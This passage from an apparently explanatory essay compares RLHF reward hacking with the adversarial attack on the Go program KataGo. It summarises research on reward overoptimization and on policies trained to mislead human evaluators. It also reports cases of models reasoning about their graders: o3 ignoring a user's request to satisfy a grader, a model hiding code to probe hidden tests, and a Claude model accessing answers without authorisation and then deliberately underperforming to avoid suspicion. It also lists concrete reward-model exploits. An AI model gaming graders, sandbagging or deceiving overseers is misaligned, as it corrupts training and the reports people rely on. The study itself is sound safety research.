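A reward model learns from comparisons between responses much like those the policy writes at the start of training. On such responses it is right more often than not, so raising its score tends to raise quality as well. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which g and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If one selects responses for a high score, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

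share = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies between responses. If quality has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, each extra point of score brings 0.75 points of quality on average. The score promises too much, but a higher score always means better responses on average.

The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured rose and then fell, so the errors cannot have been independent noise of this kind throughout. They favour the explanation that the policy drifted away from the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In other experiments with a similar setup, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

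Their experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series, with proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the 6-billion-parameter gold model chose the one it scored higher, and the researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized responses against each proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Most reinforcement learning runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

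Best-of-n is the easier method to follow in numbers, because an exact formula gives how far it moves the distribution of responses:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

R is zero for the starting policy, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the later decline offsets that rise. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

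With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4. The last column of the table assumes for simplicity that the proxy score keeps rising by 0.6 for each unit of d. In the experiments, the rise was only roughly linear.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Responses per prompt (n) | Gold reward | Proxy reward, if linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
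| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 | 2.4 |

In this example, choosing the best of six responses achieves three-quarters of the largest possible improvement, and three-quarters of the gain in score is real. At d = 2, half of the gain in score is error, and any further gain is entirely error. At d = 4, the score is at its highest, but the chosen responses are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. The last row is outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested, which ended at 60,000 responses, or a d of about 3.2.

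Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. With both methods, β was smaller for larger proxies, so quality peaked higher. A larger policy did not exploit its proxy more. The gold score improved less with a 6-billion-parameter policy than with the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

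Early in training, RLHF is much less like the Go attack than the comparison suggests. But the proxy score doesn't show when the gold model's score peaks, and Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the gold model.

The experiment may also understate the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another, so the experiment may miss errors that the gold model shares with its proxy. It also leaves out human labelling mistakes. As an example of these, they cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

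### Answer keys and tests

For some tasks, developers can supply their own win signal, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that a program must pass. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. The reward came only from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

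One process reward model, from Skywork, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last step's score served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed close to zero, peaking at 3–4%. The other, from Qwen, is designed to detect the first wrong step in a solution, so the lowest step score served as the reward. This reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy dropped to 0%, because the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model scored the sentence highly because it contains no mistake, but a check against an answer key would have given it zero.

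The reward models were probably not the only cause of the lack of progress. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, and the paper reports no comparison run that rewarded correct answers. If the policy could not have learned to solve them anyway, training could raise only the part of the score that came from the reward models' errors. The collapse with the Qwen model is clearer evidence, because a response that did not attempt the problem received the maximum reward.

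Tiwari and colleagues also tried to find out what the Skywork model was rewarding. On problems from the following year's competition, training raised the average score of the policy's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly changed during training.

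The effect of rewording is surprising because the researchers had found that rewording ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the models differed in size. But training can also push a policy toward the phrasing that most affects a reward model's scores, and a fixed test set would contain little of that phrasing.

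A direct search for weaknesses also missed the Qwen model's flaw. The researchers looked for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. The strings they found raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.237 to 0.954 but did not raise the Qwen model's score at all. The search could only add text to existing solutions, so it could not have tried leaving the solution out.

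Tests of computer programs have a different limitation. They cover only some of the cases a program must handle. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy for passing the two simplest tests of each programming problem, because a pilot study had shown that people checking programs tend to write two or three simple tests. After training, the policy often wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the human evaluators came up with. One such program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

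Answer keys and thorough tests come closest to the rules of Go as a way to decide whether an attack succeeded, but they are available mostly for tasks where developers could do without a reward model. People use RLHF for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which have no answer key.

### Human raters

For those qualities, the obvious substitute is human judgment. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the score used in training. With h as the human rating, the error in the score splits in two:

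e = (r − h) + (h − g).

The term r − h is the reward model's error in predicting people's judgments, and h − g is the error in those judgments. People who check the outputs can catch a reward model that overrates text they dislike, but not an error they share with it.

The study tested this on programming and on questions about long passages. In the question-answering task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from human judgments on this task, and another from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, giving them the passage and three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

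| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The evaluators put in no less effort after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, correctness rose, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

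In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models were never given the passages, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy was given only the beginning of each passage. The critics had GPT-4o check these fragments, and it rated 86–88% of them as having too little information to answer the question. When the critics ran the original code, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

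The critics then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the score. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The critics do not count the second result as reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall. But if correctness is the standard, a rise in score without a rise in accuracy is still an error.

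Wen and colleagues say the passages were missing by design, to imitate people who lack the time to read a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the paper had not mentioned it, and a setup without the passages is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

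The human results still show that people can fail to notice when a policy has learned to sound right, even with the passage in front of them. In the critics' run, once the reward model could check an argument against the passage and the policy had enough text to find the answer, being correct was an effective way to raise the score. So how much of a gain is real depends on whether the reward model can detect quality and whether the policy can produce it.

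Other work, using different tasks and measures, also finds approval rising while honesty falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracks became more common. On questions about politics, vague hedging ("weasel words") increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unsupported claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each increased by about 4%.

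Human ratings are also less stable than the final count in a Go game. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion on a rating question and make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. On such questions, g itself depends on whose answers are counted, so even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly could have the wrong target.

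An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how this can go wrong in a released product. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user). Before the release, some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off. But according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, the company went ahead because users had rated the update favourably in comparison tests. Users' approval was therefore both part of the reward and a check on the result, so the same error could affect both. OpenAI withdrew the update only after its release, when users complained.

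## Deliberate attack and blind optimization

Wang and colleagues set out to build a program that beats KataGo by exploiting it, whereas OpenAI did not intend to build a chatbot that flatters people. Whether this difference weakens the comparison depends on whether "attacker" refers to what the developers want, the training objective they set, or something inside the trained network.

### Aim, objective and representation

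The aim is the result people hope for. The objective is the number that training pushes up. A representation of the target is activity inside the trained network that stands for the model under attack and influences the network's behavior. Everyday language has little need to separate the three, because a human swindler has them all. He wants the money, gains when the victim errs, and has a picture of the victim in his head.

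In the Go attack, the researchers wanted to find exploits in KataGo, but the training objective rewarded only wins. The attacker would have earned just as much by becoming a better player than KataGo. The researchers' aim shaped the rest of the design, including the model of KataGo that they put in the attacker's search. Their results can be explained without assuming that the attacker's own network represented KataGo or its weaknesses. The simulated robots of Gleave and colleagues are a clearer case. Those attackers had no search and no copy of the victim, and ordinary reinforcement learning still found the positions that made the runner fall over.

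An ordinary RLHF policy has only an objective, and that objective rewards exploits only because the reward model makes mistakes.

### Why nobody has to want the exploit

The argument that RLHF leads to exploits rests on four premises, none of which is about wishes:

1. Training makes a response more probable when it scores above the policy's average.
2. For some prompts, the reward model gives a bad response a higher score than the good ones the policy usually writes.
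3. The policy writes that bad response, or a partial version that already scores better than average, often enough for training to reinforce it.
4. The gain in score is larger than any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

If all four hold, the exploit becomes more common as training goes on.

The algorithm cannot take anyone's intentions into account. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, each response y that the policy writes contributes

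(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

to the change in the network's weights. Here b is the average score for the prompt, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable. The size of the push depends on how far the score is above average, not on why it is high or on what the developers hoped for.

The weakest premise is that the policy will come across the exploit at all. If a policy would write an exploit once in a million responses, the exploit has about a 10% chance of appearing in a training run of 100,000 responses. One that it would write once in ten thousand responses would appear about ten times. Ordinary training therefore tends to find exploits close to what the policy already writes, or ones it can reach by steps that each raise the score. In Go, the attacker captured ordinary groups before it learned to capture circular ones.

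Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case from production training in which some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. Related hacking then appeared in environments outside that training. Anthropic clearly did not want this result, since it audited its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs. However, the faulty rewards may not have come from a learned reward model, so the case supports the general argument about optimization pressure better than any claim about RLHF.

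Developers can also create this pressure without using a model's output as a reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a tool that only checks a model during development. If developers use its results to decide which runs to abort or which settings to change, they will tend to keep the runs that pass, including those that pass by mistake. The post compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set.

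Even if all of this is true, the Go result may not be a good guide, because a search not aimed at exploits may find fewer and milder ones.

### What a deliberate search adds

An experiment in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this objection. The method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. The researchers used these responses defensively, to retrain the reward models.

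Let R₁ be the target reward model and R₂ the second one, both rescaled so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's responses to the prompt. The constant C makes any response below the threshold count as worse than any response above it. λ sets how strongly the policy is trained to avoid responses that R₂ scores highly, and the researchers tried values between 8 and 12.

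With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a good answer that scores 1 with both reward models earns 1 − 10 = −9. A bad answer that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. Ordinary RLHF against the target would score the good answer 0.5 points higher, while Adv-RM scores the bad one 29.5 points higher.

Much of the rest resembles ordinary RLHF. The attacking policy starts from an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and takes about as long to train as an ordinary policy on the same hardware. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, so that the policies would overoptimize.

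The first test followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller proxies trained on its labels. Under the stricter of two definitions, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above the starting model's average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time and the ordinary policy 1.3% of the time. Selection explains part of this gap, because Adv-RM made four attempts per prompt and kept the one with the largest disagreement. But without filtering, Adv-RM still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with about 3% for ordinary training on the training prompts.

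The attack's success depended heavily on the details of its objective. When the researchers gave the two reward models equal weight, the success rate fell to 16%. When they removed the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the policy could then earn a high reward with text that both models scored low. They also tried two older attacks on text classifiers, one that swaps words for synonyms and one that rewrites text in another style. Neither succeeded once under the strict definition. All of these attempts had the same hostile aim, which achieved little without a suitable objective and search method.

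The second test attacked three widely used reward models. Four people compared pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the response that people judged worse.

| Target reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary RLHF, run too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
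| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

People judged only 50 samples per method, so most of these figures have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, but Adv-RM's advantage is far larger.

The exploits also differed in kind. Adv-RM found that the Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The Llama-Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the Nemotron-4 model rewarded responses without punctuation. But the overoptimized policies in the first test often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The objection is therefore right in this experiment, since exploits were rarer and milder without a deliberate search.

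But ordinary training can produce more than quirks. The overoptimized policies trained for only 150 steps in the first test and 240 in the second. The policies of Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and one of them learned to refuse every request and praise itself for refusing. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to replace its solutions with a single empty sentence in fewer than 100 steps. These experiments used different scorers, so training length may not be the only reason for the difference.

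Adv-RM can also miss exploits that ordinary training would find, because it searches for responses on which two reward models disagree and so penalizes any exploit that fools both. Liu and colleagues found invented platform rules that fooled three judges. A search that used one of those judges as the target and another as the second model would have penalized them. The same feature may explain why Adv-RM's exploits barely transferred. Those that worked on the Skywork model had a weak effect on others, and none transferred between the Nemotron models.

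Disagreement between reward models is therefore a better defence against this kind of attack than against ordinary overoptimization. On Adv-RM's responses, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with gold scores, so large disagreement usually meant low quality. On the starting model's own responses, the correlation was −0.05, or almost no relationship. A deliberate search finds more and worse exploits of one reward model, but an undirected search can find errors that several models share, which are harder for developers to notice.

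### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided its effects into four kinds in 2018, and Gao and colleagues applied these categories to reward models. Only the fourth kind, called adversarial, involves anything like an attacker inside the network.

In the **regressional** case, the score is quality plus independent noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. Suppose quality and noise both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because they have the same distribution, half of any gain in the score is, on average, a gain in quality. The highest-scoring of 10 responses has an average score of about 2.2 and an average quality of about 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 100, the averages are about 3.5 and 1.8.

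An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary responses breaks down for unusual ones. The reward for missing punctuation is a likely example. If nearly every response in the human comparisons had normal punctuation, the reward model had little data from which to learn that leaving it out is bad.

In the **causal** case, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

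In the adversarial case, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model wrote that it would disregard the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this transcript as a vivid case, so it isn't evidence of how common the behavior is.

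Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for such manipulation but thought it plausible that later models could do it. They warned that their curves for the gold reward might then break down, perhaps abruptly. A developer who had used the curves to choose a safe stopping point could not predict this from data on weaker models.

It can be hard to tell an extremal effect from an adversarial one by looking at the output. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found look like messages to a judge and include a forged assessment. But trial and error could have produced them without the model representing a judge, if such phrases happened to raise the score and training reinforced them. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence about the model's reasoning or internal activity.

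### Models that reason about their graders

By 2026, several laboratories had published such evidence. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, which aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. Before it answers, o3 writes out a chain of thought, which the researchers searched for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given.

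Metagaming, or reasoning about rewards and oversight, increased during training. On an impossible coding task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment environments. Metagaming also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer chains of thought do not explain the rise, because it also appeared in an environment where their length stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

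One comparison suggests that the reasoning responded to incentives. Mentions of being evaluated rose sharply over training when the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but did not rise in the same way when they told it that scoring below the threshold would.

A chain of thought is imperfect evidence, because a model can mention a grader without acting on the thought, or act on such a thought without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior. They fine-tuned two copies of an o3 checkpoint, a version saved during training, on thousands of invented documents each. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the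 documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The test requires the grader and the leaders to have conflicting preferences, so that a model cannot satisfy both. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's supposed preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which they broke that promise.

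| Checkpoint | Documents say grader rewards completion | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. Tests also covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly chose the style attributed to the grader over those attributed to users, company leaders and an invented European law. When the documents gave two of the other parties conflicting preferences, its choices changed comparatively little during training, so the trend was mostly specific to the grader, though its strength varied by task.

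Højmark and colleagues also compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained in reward hacking. The original shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained version by 86. An objective that rewards exploits can therefore help produce a network that tracks the source of its reward, even though the objective contains no such instruction.

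These results come mainly from graders that score code, not from reward models fitted to human preferences. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, and the beliefs were artificial. The results show that reinforcement learning can make behavior depend on beliefs about a grader, but they don't show how strongly ordinary RLHF does this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports evidence that is closer to RLHF, because it comes from training in which other models graded the behavior. The researchers studied a related version of the model using a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each training transcript and looked for signs that the model was representing a grader.

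Such signs were common in some coding environments, but the model's text almost never mentioned them. Most were what Anthropic calls nominal, meaning that the activity reflected only the existence of a grader. Some were exploitative, meaning that the model appeared to be considering how a grader would interpret its actions. These occurred almost only in environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for grader exploitation. Both kinds became more common during training. Because the tool can invent content, the researchers compared its results with a simpler measure of internal activity, which broadly agreed.

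They then tested whether the representation affected behavior by shifting the model's internal activity away from patterns linked to being graded. The model's reward fell, and it less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The substance of its solutions changed little. Some of the reward therefore depended on the model's representation of a grader, but that part came mostly from how the model presented its work. These habits resemble the minor quirks of the overoptimized policies in the Adv-RM experiment.

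### Between awareness and attack

These models resemble a deliberate attacker more than the Go attacker does in one respect. They represent what scores them, and that representation affects what they do, whereas there is no evidence that the Go attacker's network did anything similar. But an effective attacker also needs to be right about its target's weaknesses, and these models often were not. OpenAI's researchers note that a model can correctly recognize an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions. In the part of o3's training they studied, metagaming rose while the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote about being graded, but that its rate of successful cheating in training environments was at or near the lowest of Anthropic's recent models.

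Some cases look like deliberate attacks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic documented a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues cite both cases. The first model gathered information about the scorer and the second tried to avoid detection, and both behaviors go beyond repeating whatever scored well before. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

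It is unclear how much of this behavior safety training removes. In OpenAI's study, metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples on the impossible coding task before the rest of o3's training and in 58.3% in the released model. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In ordinary use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

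The studies also leave open why a model would seek reward. It might pursue a grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The measure that Højmark and colleagues used does not distinguish between these motives. Reading the chain of thought may not help either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model's reasoning contained so many layers of guesses about what others wanted it to think that nearly any interpretation was possible.

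Whether a model exploits a reward model deliberately matters little while the reward model supplies the training signal, because the objective rewards exploits either way. It matters more for a final check that plays no part in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a model would have an incentive to fool such a check only if it understood its situation and had long-term objectives. Evidence that a model tracks its grader supports the first condition but does not establish that the model has long-term objectives.

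## Queries, computation and human labels

An attacker needs an incentive and enough attempts to find a weakness. The Go attackers could query KataGo as often as their hardware allowed, and a reward model can score millions of a language model's responses during RLHF. Limits on queries are therefore a weak reason to expect less exploitation from a language model. Human judgments are scarce in RLHF, but the Go attack does not need them.

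Both procedures have at least gray-box access. RLHF developers also hold the reward model's weights, but algorithms such as PPO use only the score.

### What the Go attacks cost

Wang and colleagues report both the win rate of each attack and the computation it used, to rule out that it won only by training longer. They measure computation in V100 GPU-days. One GPU-day is a day of running one V100, an Nvidia chip common in machine learning.

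| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (V100 GPU-days) | 20.4 | 2,223.2 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's computation | 0.13% | 14.0% | – |
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Share of KataGo's games | 0.16% | 1.8% | – |

Training the cyclic-adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games. Its average training game took about 190 GPU-seconds, ten times as long as the pass-adversary's. Late in the cyclic-adversary's training, KataGo searched with up to 131,072 visits per move, and the researchers had to run that search in every game. A single evaluation by KataGo's newest network also takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as one by the attacker's much smaller network.

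A usable exploit appeared well before training ended. After 749.6 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's computation, the cyclic-adversary won 64.6% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206.2 GPU-days, it won 94%. The remaining roughly one thousand GPU-days raised this only to 95.7%, although they also prepared the adversary for deeper search.

KataGo had played 56.6 million games against itself, and people had been playing against it and studying with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. The attacker found the circular-group exploit in about a million games because its training rewarded it for KataGo's mistakes, so the number of games alone does not explain its success. RLHF also rewards a policy for the mistakes of a fixed model, so its query count is worth comparing with the attacker's.

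### Ten million scored responses

Liu and colleagues trained policies against language-model judges for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the policy write several responses to each prompt, in this case eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Over 1,200 steps, the judge scored about 1.2 million responses if the batch size is the number of responses, or about 9.8 million if it is the number of prompts.

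The larger figure is probably right. Liu and colleagues trained with a software library called verl. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), a page of verl's documentation, defines the batch size as the number of prompts, so the number of responses is the batch size times the samples per prompt. Training would have used each of the roughly 117,000 available prompts about ten times, with the policy generating about 84 responses to each in total. On this count, the gold judge's scores began to rise sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, or 6 to 8 million scored responses.

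The policy therefore made nearly ten times as many finished attempts as the cyclic adversary played games. But the Go attacker made far more queries within each game. Suppose a game lasts 200 moves, half of them the attacker's. At 600 visits per move, the attacker's search makes 60,000 passes down its tree of possible moves in that game, and many of those passes need a new evaluation from KataGo's network. Over a million games, that makes about 60 billion passes. So the policy made nearly ten times as many queries as the attacker if a query means a finished attempt, but several thousand times fewer if it means a step in planning.

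Comparing GPU-days is also inconclusive. Training a policy against a reasoning judge took 64 Nvidia A100 chips about 120 hours, or 320 A100-days, with half the chips training the policy and half running the judge. Wang and colleagues found one A100 equivalent to about three V100s. At that ratio, the run would be roughly 900 to 1,000 V100 GPU-days, less than half the cyclic-adversary's total. But they measured the ratio by timing Go games, and it may be quite different for language models. The number of queries per GPU-day also differs greatly. Evaluating a Go position once takes a single pass through a network, while Liu and colleagues' high-effort judge wrote nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning on average before giving a score, and each token takes a pass through a much larger network.

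Comparing each attack with the training of its own target avoids some of these problems. The times that Liu and colleagues report imply that fine-tuning a reasoning judge took between 30 and 65 A100-days. Training the policy therefore took roughly five to ten times as much computation as fine-tuning the judge, whereas training the cyclic-adversary took about a seventh as much as training KataGo. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the judge's figure leaves out its pretraining. Still, RLHF doesn't require the computation used against a reward model to be small compared with that used to fit it.

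Computation does limit some designs. Liu and colleagues used a judge that compares responses in pairs, so the number of judgments grew roughly with the square of the number of responses. Eight responses, for example, make 28 pairs. Training took about six times as long, and the researchers ran no larger experiments of this kind.

### Attackers who can be shut out

Someone attacking a deployed system from outside has fewer opportunities. The operator can limit requests, charge for them or close the attacker's account. At 1,000 requests a day, making 9.8 million would take about 27 years. Thousands of similar requests may also alert the operator before the attack succeeds.

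An outsider may also see only the system's final actions. Wang and colleagues considered an attack on KataGo that would train another network to predict its move probabilities from its play, instead of reading them directly. They did not try this from scratch. An earlier attack of this type, on simulated control tasks, had needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate its victim, and they expected Go to need more.

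Rate limits offer less protection when the attacker can practise on another system. The Go expert on Wang's team had learned the exploit from game records, so he needed very few games against the bot he beat. The researchers suggest that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

Developers cannot limit queries during RLHF in the same way, because every training step uses them. The same scores that could reveal an error in the reward model also determine which responses the algorithm reinforces. A limit of 100,000 scores would end Liu and colleagues' run after about 12 steps, before the policy had learned much. The pattern of queries doesn't look suspicious either, since the algorithm is supposed to generate eight variations on an answer and keep the features that score well. Developers can stop training early, but that prevents any further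 real improvement as well as further exploits.

### KL divergence as a second budget

Developers can measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, using KL divergence, instead of counting queries. Gao and colleagues describe KL divergence as "a resource to be spent". For best-of-n sampling, they calculate it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 10 nats for 60,000 responses. Once n is large, each extra 2.3 nats requires ten times as many responses.

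In one example from their experiments, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters chose among a small policy's answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses (n) | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.6 | A tornado, described at length | 0.90 | −0.34 |
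| 30,000 | 9.3 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared within the first ten responses, but further search replaced it with worse ones that the proxy scored higher. The gold reward model also erred, scoring the pothole answer above the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues caution that scores for single questions are much less regular than averages over many.

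They treated the formula for best-of-n divergence as exact, as did several other papers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With large n, best-of-n almost always selects the higher-scoring output, raising its probability from one half to nearly one. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000 and keeps growing with n.

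The formula fails there because the model keeps producing the same outputs, so extra samples add nothing new. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. To keep the error to at most 0.1 nats when n = 60,000, δ must be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A long answer easily meets this condition. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.7, the whole answer would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A two-word answer to a riddle, such as "A sponge", may well not meet it, so the formula is less reliable for short answers.

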